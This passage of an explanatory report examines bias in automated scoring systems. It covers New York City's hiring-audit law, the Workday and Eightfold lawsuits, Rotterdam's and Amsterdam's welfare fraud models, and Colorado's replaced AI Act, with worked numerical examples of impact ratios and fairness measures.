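Neither proposal changes Title VII, and applicants can still sue for disparate impact. As the National Law Review points out, employers would remain liable but lose an accepted way to defend themselves. Judges may continue to rely on the validation principles after the withdrawal. But if employers stop keeping records, applicants will find it harder to show a disparity.

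### What New York City's law requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

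The definition covers software based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation. But the tool counts only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone
- the output carries more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment

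Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and experience and an interview 30% each. The employer needs an audit because the score carries the most weight. If it gave all three equal weight, it wouldn't need one, even though the software and the applicants would be the same. A recruiter who looks at the score before reading a CV may also rely on it more than the official weights suggest.

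The employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets the definition, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. It does not have to register the tool or tell the city why it considers the tool exempt. The law's drafters meant to cover most such tools but narrowed the scope late in the process, according to the human resources association SHRM.

The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The "impact ratio" is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

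The rates at which men and women score above the median can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an assessment, and 53 men and 47 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 47/53 = 0.89. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 4/16 = 0.25, but the employer could still publish the 0.89.

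The calculation also excludes some people. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city doesn't allow auditors to estimate race from names and addresses, as Upstart's monitor did, so they can't assign an applicant to a racial group if she declines to state her race. The published summary must give the number of such applicants, along with the source of the data, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios.

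Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice must describe the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although the figure might help an applicant sue under other laws. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the scores predict job performance, look for a less discriminatory alternative, or test for bias by age or disability. The 1978 guidelines treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate the procedure, but Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish it.

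### How pooled data can hide a disparity

Many employers buy the same software, and the city's rules let an auditor combine their records in one audit. An employer may rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The hypothetical figures below show the risk.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
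| Employer B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Combined | 180 of 500 (36%) | 163 of 500 (32.6%) | 0.91 |

Women do worse than men at each employer, and both employers would fail the four-fifths test. The combined figure of 0.91 passes because 300 of the 500 women applied to Employer A, which accepts far more people. Both employers could publish the combined figure. Pooling can also hide a serious disparity at one employer if another favours women.

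Allowing pooling makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, and a new customer has no records. An auditor could avoid most of the problem by calculating the ratio within each employer first and then averaging the results, but the rules don't require this.

### Why so few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM that the law is "absolutely toothless".

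An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may use it in a way that falls outside the law's definition, or may be ignoring the law. Applicants can't tell which is the case, and neither could the investigators, so the numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. If employers without a covered tool had to say so and explain why, posting neither an audit nor an explanation would clearly be a violation.

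The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Consumer Reports describes the researchers' concern that employers post favourable results and withhold bad ones. A bad ratio could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise that publishing it is riskier than breaking the city's law. The fines are small by comparison, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though they can add up over time. If employers do withhold bad results, the average published ratio will be better than the average across all tools.

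The city also had trouble interpreting this silence. The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

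RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The city's department had found one. The definition leaves room for argument about each instance, but the gap suggests that the department was missing problems even at companies it had reviewed. Enforcement that relies on complaints also suits this law poorly, because an applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected her.

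The department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools and other algorithms affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the audits would still have no pass mark or test of validity.

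Since January 1, 2026, Illinois employers have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and they may not use it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt 2026). The law also bans using postal codes as a proxy for a protected class. It therefore limits both an input to the decision and the outcome, while New York City's law mainly requires measurement.

### Mobley v. Workday

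Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

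Workday replied that it could not be liable because it was not his prospective employer, the law firm Maynard Nexsen reports. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. Federal employment law also covers an employer's agents, and she found it plausible that customers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. Her reasoning relied heavily on how much the software was alleged to decide, Akin Gump explains, so a company that sold employers a spreadsheet would not become their agent.

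The practical case for this reading is strong. The developer chooses the target and the data, and a single design choice can affect applicants at thousands of companies. An employer may not know how the score works or have enough applicants to detect a disparity. But Workday says its customers control their hiring decisions. An employer that sets an unnecessary requirement could cause a disparity that the developer did not choose and may not be able to see. A court can take this into account under the agency theory, since the claimant must still prove what the software did.

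In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. She found that the applicants had plausibly described a uniform policy and that their claims would "rise and fall together", even though Workday's customers hire for very different jobs (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)). Workday can challenge the decision once both sides have exchanged evidence.

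Workday then argued that applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, because the relevant section protects a person's "status as an employee", which an applicant does not yet have. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, have agreed with this reading. A court in the same California district rejected it in 2017, but Workday argued that a 2024 Supreme Court ruling had undermined that decision. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an organisation for older Americans, supported the applicants.

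The judge sided with the applicants. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the Ninth Circuit will probably not consider the question until later in the case. Because two other appeals courts disagree with her, the claim could eventually reach the Supreme Court.

In June 2026, a judge also let the applicants' claims under California law proceed. Workday had argued that the law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge allowed the claims because the alleged discrimination took place at Workday's California headquarters. If higher courts agree, California law could cover much of the country's hiring software.

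None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software disadvantages older applicants. The case is important partly because the other rules don't cover age. The 1978 guidelines exclude it, and New York City's auditors don't have to test for it. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age claims out of its opinion, reasoning that they don't raise the same constitutional problems as claims about race.

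### The Eightfold suit

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold's software ranks candidates for large employers. Kistler and Bhaumik alleged that the company collected information about applicants and scored their likely success in a job from 0 to 5, without telling them or letting them correct mistakes. They did not need to show that the scores were biased to bring this claim.

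Under the Act, a "consumer report" can include not only credit information but also information about someone's character or personal characteristics that a company supplies to an employer for a hiring decision. The employer must get the applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. These rules have long applied to criminal background checks. If they also apply to Eightfold's scores, a candidate could see the information behind her score and dispute it before the employer rejected her.

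The applicants' argument fits the wording of the Act fairly well. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly "assembles or evaluates" information about people to supply reports to others, and a company that scores candidates for employers arguably does both. The CFPB took a similar view of hiring scores in a 2024 circular, which it withdrew in May 2025.

Eightfold says it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. The source of the data is important to its legal position. If an employer uses the software only to sort its own applications, Eightfold looks more like a software supplier than a credit bureau. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar distinction in 2019, when it held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency merely because lenders used its software to assess mortgage applications. If Eightfold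 adds information from elsewhere, it looks much more like a credit bureau.

If the applicants win, a candidate could correct a missing qualification or a wrong employment date, but she still could not dispute the decision to train the software on the careers of people employers favoured in the past.

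## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A city's records of welfare fraud cover only the people officials decided to investigate, so a model trained on them has much the same weakness as hiring software trained on the careers of people employers favoured. Rotterdam and Amsterdam used such records to build models for choosing whom to check. Rotterdam scored roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a year from 2017 to 2021. Amsterdam tried its model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, then abandoned it.

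Investigators in both cities could demand bank statements from the people chosen and visit their homes. In Rotterdam, small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

Neither Rotterdam nor Amsterdam had a rulebook for building a welfare fraud scoring system. Dutch law bans direct and indirect discrimination and requires public bodies to explain their decisions. The government also offered cities voluntary tools, including a handbook on non-discrimination and a human rights impact assessment, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But an advisory committee for Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, found that concrete norms were still largely missing on questions such as which variables a city may use (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). The committee used Rotterdam's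 model as its test case.

### Rotterdam's 315 variables

Rotterdam built its welfare fraud model with the consultancy Accenture. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the version used in 2020 and 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood and marital status. About 20 concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' opinions of a person, including their appearance. The model was trained to predict whether an investigation would find a breach of the rules, using the results of earlier investigations. Breaches included honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

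El Aazani and colleagues point out that for some of the caseworkers' notes, the model recorded only whether a note existed, so a compliment and a complaint had the same effect.

Rotterdam gave the journalists the model and its code but refused to release the training data. It then disclosed the data by accident, in the source code of some charts. To isolate the effect of a characteristic, the journalists made two copies of the data, changed that characteristic for everyone and compared the scores. They counted a score as high-risk if it would have been in the top 10% of scores in the original data.

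| Characteristic changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 times as many people in the high-risk group |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as many |
| Age | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, higher for younger people |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man (several variables) | More than 5 times as many |

Rotterdam ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year, so even a small increase could lead to an investigation for someone near the cutoff. When the journalists gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother, over 26% scored above the high-risk threshold.

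Parenthood shows why the method is useful. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the data. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the high-risk group grew to only 1.09 times its normal size. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

These tests show that the model penalised certain characteristics, but not that the penalties were inaccurate. The journalists did not have the results of past investigations, so they couldn't check whether young people, for example, broke the rules more often. Changing one fact at a time can also create improbable people, such as a parent over 60 with a toddler. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

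The model was not very accurate either. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If "50% better" refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, the model would have found one in about 32 of every 100 investigations, and the other 68 people would have been investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's accuracy curve, called it "essentially random guessing".

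In its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and produce biased results. The auditors could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and found no guidelines for checking whether an algorithm worked better than the method it replaced. The developers had written code to test whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it.

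Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after changing its variables four times. The city said its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. It later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

### What selective records teach a model

The training data came from 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023), which reprinted part of the WIRED story. About half of the people investigated had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. Rotterdam had selected some people for investigation at random and others because of anonymous tips or as part of a campaign against a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

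Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women receive the wrong benefit amount. The city checks 500 men at random and finds 100 errors. It checks 500 women only after receiving tips about them, and because tips are often right, it finds 250. A model trained on these records would estimate the risk at 20% for men and 50% for women, although the true rates are the same. The false difference arises because the city chose men and women in different ways. Checking more women would not cause it by itself, since a random check of 1,000 women would have found about 200 errors, which is still 20%.

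The error can then sustain itself. If the city uses the model to select the highest-scoring women, next year's records will again contain many women with errors and few men. Caseworkers can make this worse by judging unclear cases more harshly for one group. The welfare office has no investigation records for people it trusted, which is the reverse of the gap in lending, where repayment records are missing for people the lender distrusted.

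Selective records can also leave the model with very little evidence about a group. Age was by far the most influential variable in Rotterdam's model, yet the city's dataset included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

A city can detect these problems by continuing to check some people at random, as El Aazani and colleagues recommend, and testing the model on those cases alone. Rotterdam checked some people at random, but it combined the results with its other records to train the model.

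### Why Amsterdam tried

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and had used an algorithm to create risk profiles. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's project in 2025, and the Pulitzer Center republished the investigation as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

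Amsterdam officials had a reasonable case for trying Smart Check. Caseworkers already screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people". A better screen would bother fewer people and catch mistakes before they turned into debts. The city estimated that Smart Check could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city was prepared to find out that the system didn't work.

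Amsterdam's developers used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so staff can see what raised a score. El Aazani and colleagues considered Rotterdam's model, which combined 500 decision trees, too complex to explain to the people it selected.

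According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

But Amsterdam's training data had the same basic weakness as Rotterdam's. They came from 3,400 earlier investigations, and the developers had to predict a label, "investigation-worthy", that the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

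### Choosing a fairness measure

The city's team then had to decide what would count as a fair error. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on several measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
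| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because the model was more often wrong when it flagged them. Amsterdam chose the second measure, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

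The city's choice can leave innocent people in one group at greater risk of being flagged. By these figures, 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the records needed no investigation. If the city reduced wrongful flags to 13.7 per 100 applicants in both groups, an innocent Dutch applicant would have a 26% chance of being flagged (13.7/53) and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance (13.7/40). The third measure would show this gap, but it depends more on knowing who was innocent, and the records may overstate how many non-Dutch applicants needed investigation.

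When the groups differ in the share of people who need investigation, an imperfect model can't satisfy all these measures at once, but some of them can improve together. If the model flags fewer innocent non-Dutch applicants, for instance, the gaps on the first three measures can all shrink. Lighthouse Reports' argument that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another is therefore too strong.

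### Correcting the first model

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Removing nationality and sex from the model's variables had not prevented these differences.

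The team also measured the caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, the opposite of the model's pattern.

The developers reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating. The developers count each of the 40 Western cases as 1.25 people and each of the 60 non-Western cases as 0.83, so both add up to about 50. They swap the two weights for applicants with the other label. The weighted data then show equal risk in both groups, which makes the model less likely to penalise characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

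This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The developers didn't try to correct the bias against men, and it remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this disparity grew. The city had not tested for it, and it was discovered only when Lighthouse Reports analysed the data. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and officials decided to try it on live applications.

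### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

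The model led to extra investigations because it flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, having learned from records in which over half the people needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cut-off would have solved this. The city would then have had to repeat its fairness tests, because a new cut-off can change the gaps between groups. Nobody has clearly explained why the bias reversed.

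Nearly 1,600 applications may be too few to measure such a gap reliably. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 of 800. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the same 22% gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. Results for smaller groups, such as migrant women, would be even less certain.

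The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced caseworkers' screening, so there were no parallel results to compare it with, but the 2025 article describes a human reviewing the same applications. A pilot that randomly assigned some applications to caseworkers alone would have given a clearer answer.

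De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

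Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a decision to accept bias. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

### Whether to score people at all

Amsterdam's experience can be read as evidence that voluntary precautions work. The city tested its model for bias, listed it in the Algorithm Register, gave journalists several versions of it and stopped using it after a few months. For about four years, Rotterdam used a model with obvious proxies.

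But this care depended on the people in charge. Rotterdam had also written a bias test, but no rule required anyone to run it. No rule set a limit on bias in Amsterdam either, so a more determined alderman could have continued. Members of parliament asked whether it was fair that residents' legal protection depended on whether their city chose to use risk profiling (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

Other critics thought no amount of testing would have made Smart Check acceptable. In late 2021 the city had consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. The council objected to the use of age and other variables, and the developers removed some of them. In March 2022 the council still called for the project to end. It argued that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.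 The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

The low rate of problem cases, 3%, also makes the technical task harder. Caseworkers flagged about 70 people in every 1,000, and somewhat fewer than half of them had a problem. To do at least as well, a model that found all 30 problem cases could wrongly flag no more than 40 of the other 970 people, or about 4%. The first model wrongly flagged 26% of innocent Dutch applicants in its test records, although those records contained far more suspicious cases than ordinary applications do.

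Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that reweighting could ever be enough. A model that treats migrants fairly overall may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in one neighbourhood, and such biases are hard to detect in small groups. He also questioned whether a city should use past behaviour to judge what people will do. He suggested using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. In Rotterdam, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) had similarly urged the city council to help recipients with their paperwork instead of profiling them.

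Much of de Zwart's criticism also applies to caseworkers, who judge people by their past and have biases of their own. A city that rejects scoring still has to decide whom to check. It could check people at random, or check everyone, as Amsterdam did until 2007 with home visits, but either would mean investigating more honest people. The objectors' argument about authority is stronger. The pilot could show whether the model was accurate, but not whether the city should score every applicant for suspicion. Amsterdam's elected council should have debated that question before officials spent years on the design. Instead, its members learned of the project in March 2023, just before the pilot.

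Giving benefit recipients a way to contest the results may not win their consent. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

### Dutch guidance since the pilots

In November 2023, the Algorithm Audit committee advised allowing risk profiling under strict conditions, and more freely if the purpose is to help people correct mistakes. Its advice is not binding. The committee judged 17 possible variables for a city that uses the checks mainly for control. It accepted six, including missed appointments, type of household and age, and rejected 11, including sex, postal code, low literacy, number of children and caseworkers' ratings of assertiveness. It accepted age because cities already treat people differently by age with good reason,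 for example by exempting pensioners from these checks. Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, had called the use of age discriminatory.

Public information about these systems still depends largely on what each city decides to disclose. Bagchi's *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (2025) studied the ten largest Dutch municipalities and called for a mandatory Algorithm Register and the publication of impact assessments. The government has a national Algorithm Framework to guide public bodies, but Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that officials often don't know it or find it too complex. Entries in the register are often incomplete, and algorithms that cities buy from suppliers tend to be overlooked.

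Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling systems in policing, social security and migration, and to stop using them until a ban takes effect (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Cities would then no longer be able to choose whether to use them. Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues, from more than ten years of research, that these systems have systematically led to human rights violations. The EU's AI Act instead treats them as high-risk and regulates how developers build and test them, so a city that meets its duties under the Act can still decide to score people for suspicion.

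## Colorado's law for many kinds of decision

The 2024 Colorado AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, covered lending, hiring, housing, public benefits and several other fields. It would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained, but legislators repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, mainly gives people information and a chance to contest a decision. A separate Colorado law still requires insurers to test for discrimination.

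### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. These decisions concerned education, employment, financial services, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The list is similar to the EU AI Act's high-risk categories.

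Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act's definition covered unlawful differential impact as well as unlawful differential treatment, so discrimination did not have to be intentional. A developer that followed the Act's more specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care unless shown otherwise, as Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises. Deployers had a similar presumption.

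Those requirements reflected what each side could know. The developer had to tell deployers about the training data, the system's limits and how it had tested for discrimination. The deployer had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. Either one had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had caused discrimination. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

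Banks and insurers could comply with the Act through the rules of their own industries. An insurer complied if it was subject to Colorado's insurance law on algorithms. A bank complied if its supervisors examined it under rules or guidance that were at least as strict as the Act and required regular audits for discrimination. Banks would have struggled to comply this way in 2026, because the new federal guidance on model risk management has no section on fair lending and excludes generative AI.

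The Act required companies to examine their choices of target variable, fairness measure and acceptable disparity, but did not prescribe any of them. It left the attorney general and the courts to decide whether companies had been careful enough.

### Repeal before the start date

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024, but he complained that it created a "complex compliance regime" and he formed a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. An update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) reports that in August 2025 legislators postponed the Act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

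In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block the Act. The federal government moved to join the case. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami, describes this as the government's first intervention against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement. On May 14 Polis signed the replacement, which had passed both houses by large majorities.

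The 2024 Act therefore never governed any decisions, so nobody can measure how much discrimination its assessments would have prevented or what they would have cost.

### The two laws compared

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The definition includes any technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking or other output used in decisions about people, with exceptions for tools such as ordinary spreadsheets. It doesn't mention AI, so a scorecard whose points a manager chose by hand could come under this law, though it would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act.

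| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation | Uses, limits, training data, tests for discrimination | Uses, known limits and risks, categories of training data |
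| Notice before a decision | Required | Required; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse outcome | Main reasons, the system's role, the data and their sources | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
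| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Records that show compliance, for three years |

The 2024 Act already included human review in appeals, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it as a new right. The new Act makes the review more demanding. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not default to the software's output. But an employer that rejects 10,000 applicants could argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable, whereas the older test, technical feasibility, made it harder to refuse.

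The change to the developer's documentation may matter more, because developers must now disclose "known" risks, and a developer that never tests its score for bias will not know of any.

The 2026 Act helps people who sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. It confirms that a developer can be liable along with the deployer if the deployer used the system as the developer intended. Courts divide the liability according to fault, and neither company can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. In the Workday case, by contrast, the applicants had to argue that the developer was acting as the employers' agent to bring it under federal employment law.

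The Act has special rules for several fields. A lender can combine the state notice with the federal adverse action notice if the result satisfies both laws. This exception covers only notices, so a refused borrower can still request human review, which Regulation B does not provide. Hospitals and other bodies covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the Act, except when they make employment decisions. A hospital using the care management score would usually have to give patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

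The Act covers public benefits but excludes certain activities related to fraud prevention. It is unclear whether that exclusion would cover a welfare fraud score like Rotterdam's.

### One refused tenant

A hypothetical Denver landlord with 80 employees buys tenant scores that run from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone who scores below 60. A woman scores 52 because the model takes off 20 points for an eviction case on her record.

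Under the 2024 Act, the most important work would have happened before she applied. The developer would have told the landlord how it had tested the score for discrimination, and the landlord would have assessed the risk each year. Suppose the landlord estimated applicants' race and found that it had approved 240 of 400 Black applicants and 480 of 600 white ones. The adverse impact ratio is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The landlord would then have had good reason to check whether old eviction cases predict unpaid rent, and whether another score would predict it as well with a smaller gap. The Act did not specifically require this calculation, however, so a less careful landlord could have missed the gap.

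The woman would also have received the main reasons for her refusal, a chance to correct her data and an appeal.

Under the 2026 Act, the applicant learns from a notice on the landlord's website that the landlord uses a score. Within 30 days of refusing her, the landlord must describe the decision and the score's part in it. The statute doesn't expressly require the landlord to give reasons, but the first draft of the attorney general's rules, published in August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), did. A reference to "internal standards" would not have been enough. If her score was a principal reason, the landlord would also have had to disclose it and the data behind it.

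If the eviction case belongs to someone else with the same name, she can get the record corrected and ask for reconsideration. Her score should then rise to 72. If the case is hers but her old landlord dropped it after she paid, the record may contain nothing to correct. A human reviewer could still look at her receipts and approve her.

Neither remedy narrows the racial gap much. If 10% of refused applicants ask for a review and half of them succeed, 8 of the 160 refused Black applicants and 6 of the 120 refused white applicants get a flat. Approval rates rise to 62% for Black applicants and 81% for white applicants, so the ratio between them improves only from 0.75 to 0.77. An applicant could sue for discrimination, but the new Act does not require the landlord to compile the figures she would need.

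### Cost and vagueness against prevention

The best argument against the 2024 Act is that a company could spend heavily on compliance without learning whether it had complied. If the landlord's ratio were 0.85, it could not tell from the Act whether reasonable care required a different score. A company that buys its software may also be unable to examine the model, and critics warned that smaller companies would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Some might give up automated scores, but that would not necessarily make their decisions fairer, because staff can be biased too, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers.

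Complaints about vagueness have continued since the law was narrowed. The 2026 Act applies when an output is a "non-de minimis" factor in a decision and affects the outcome. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that this threshold is too low and that ambiguity in the law could discourage innovation. The association pointed to California's rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

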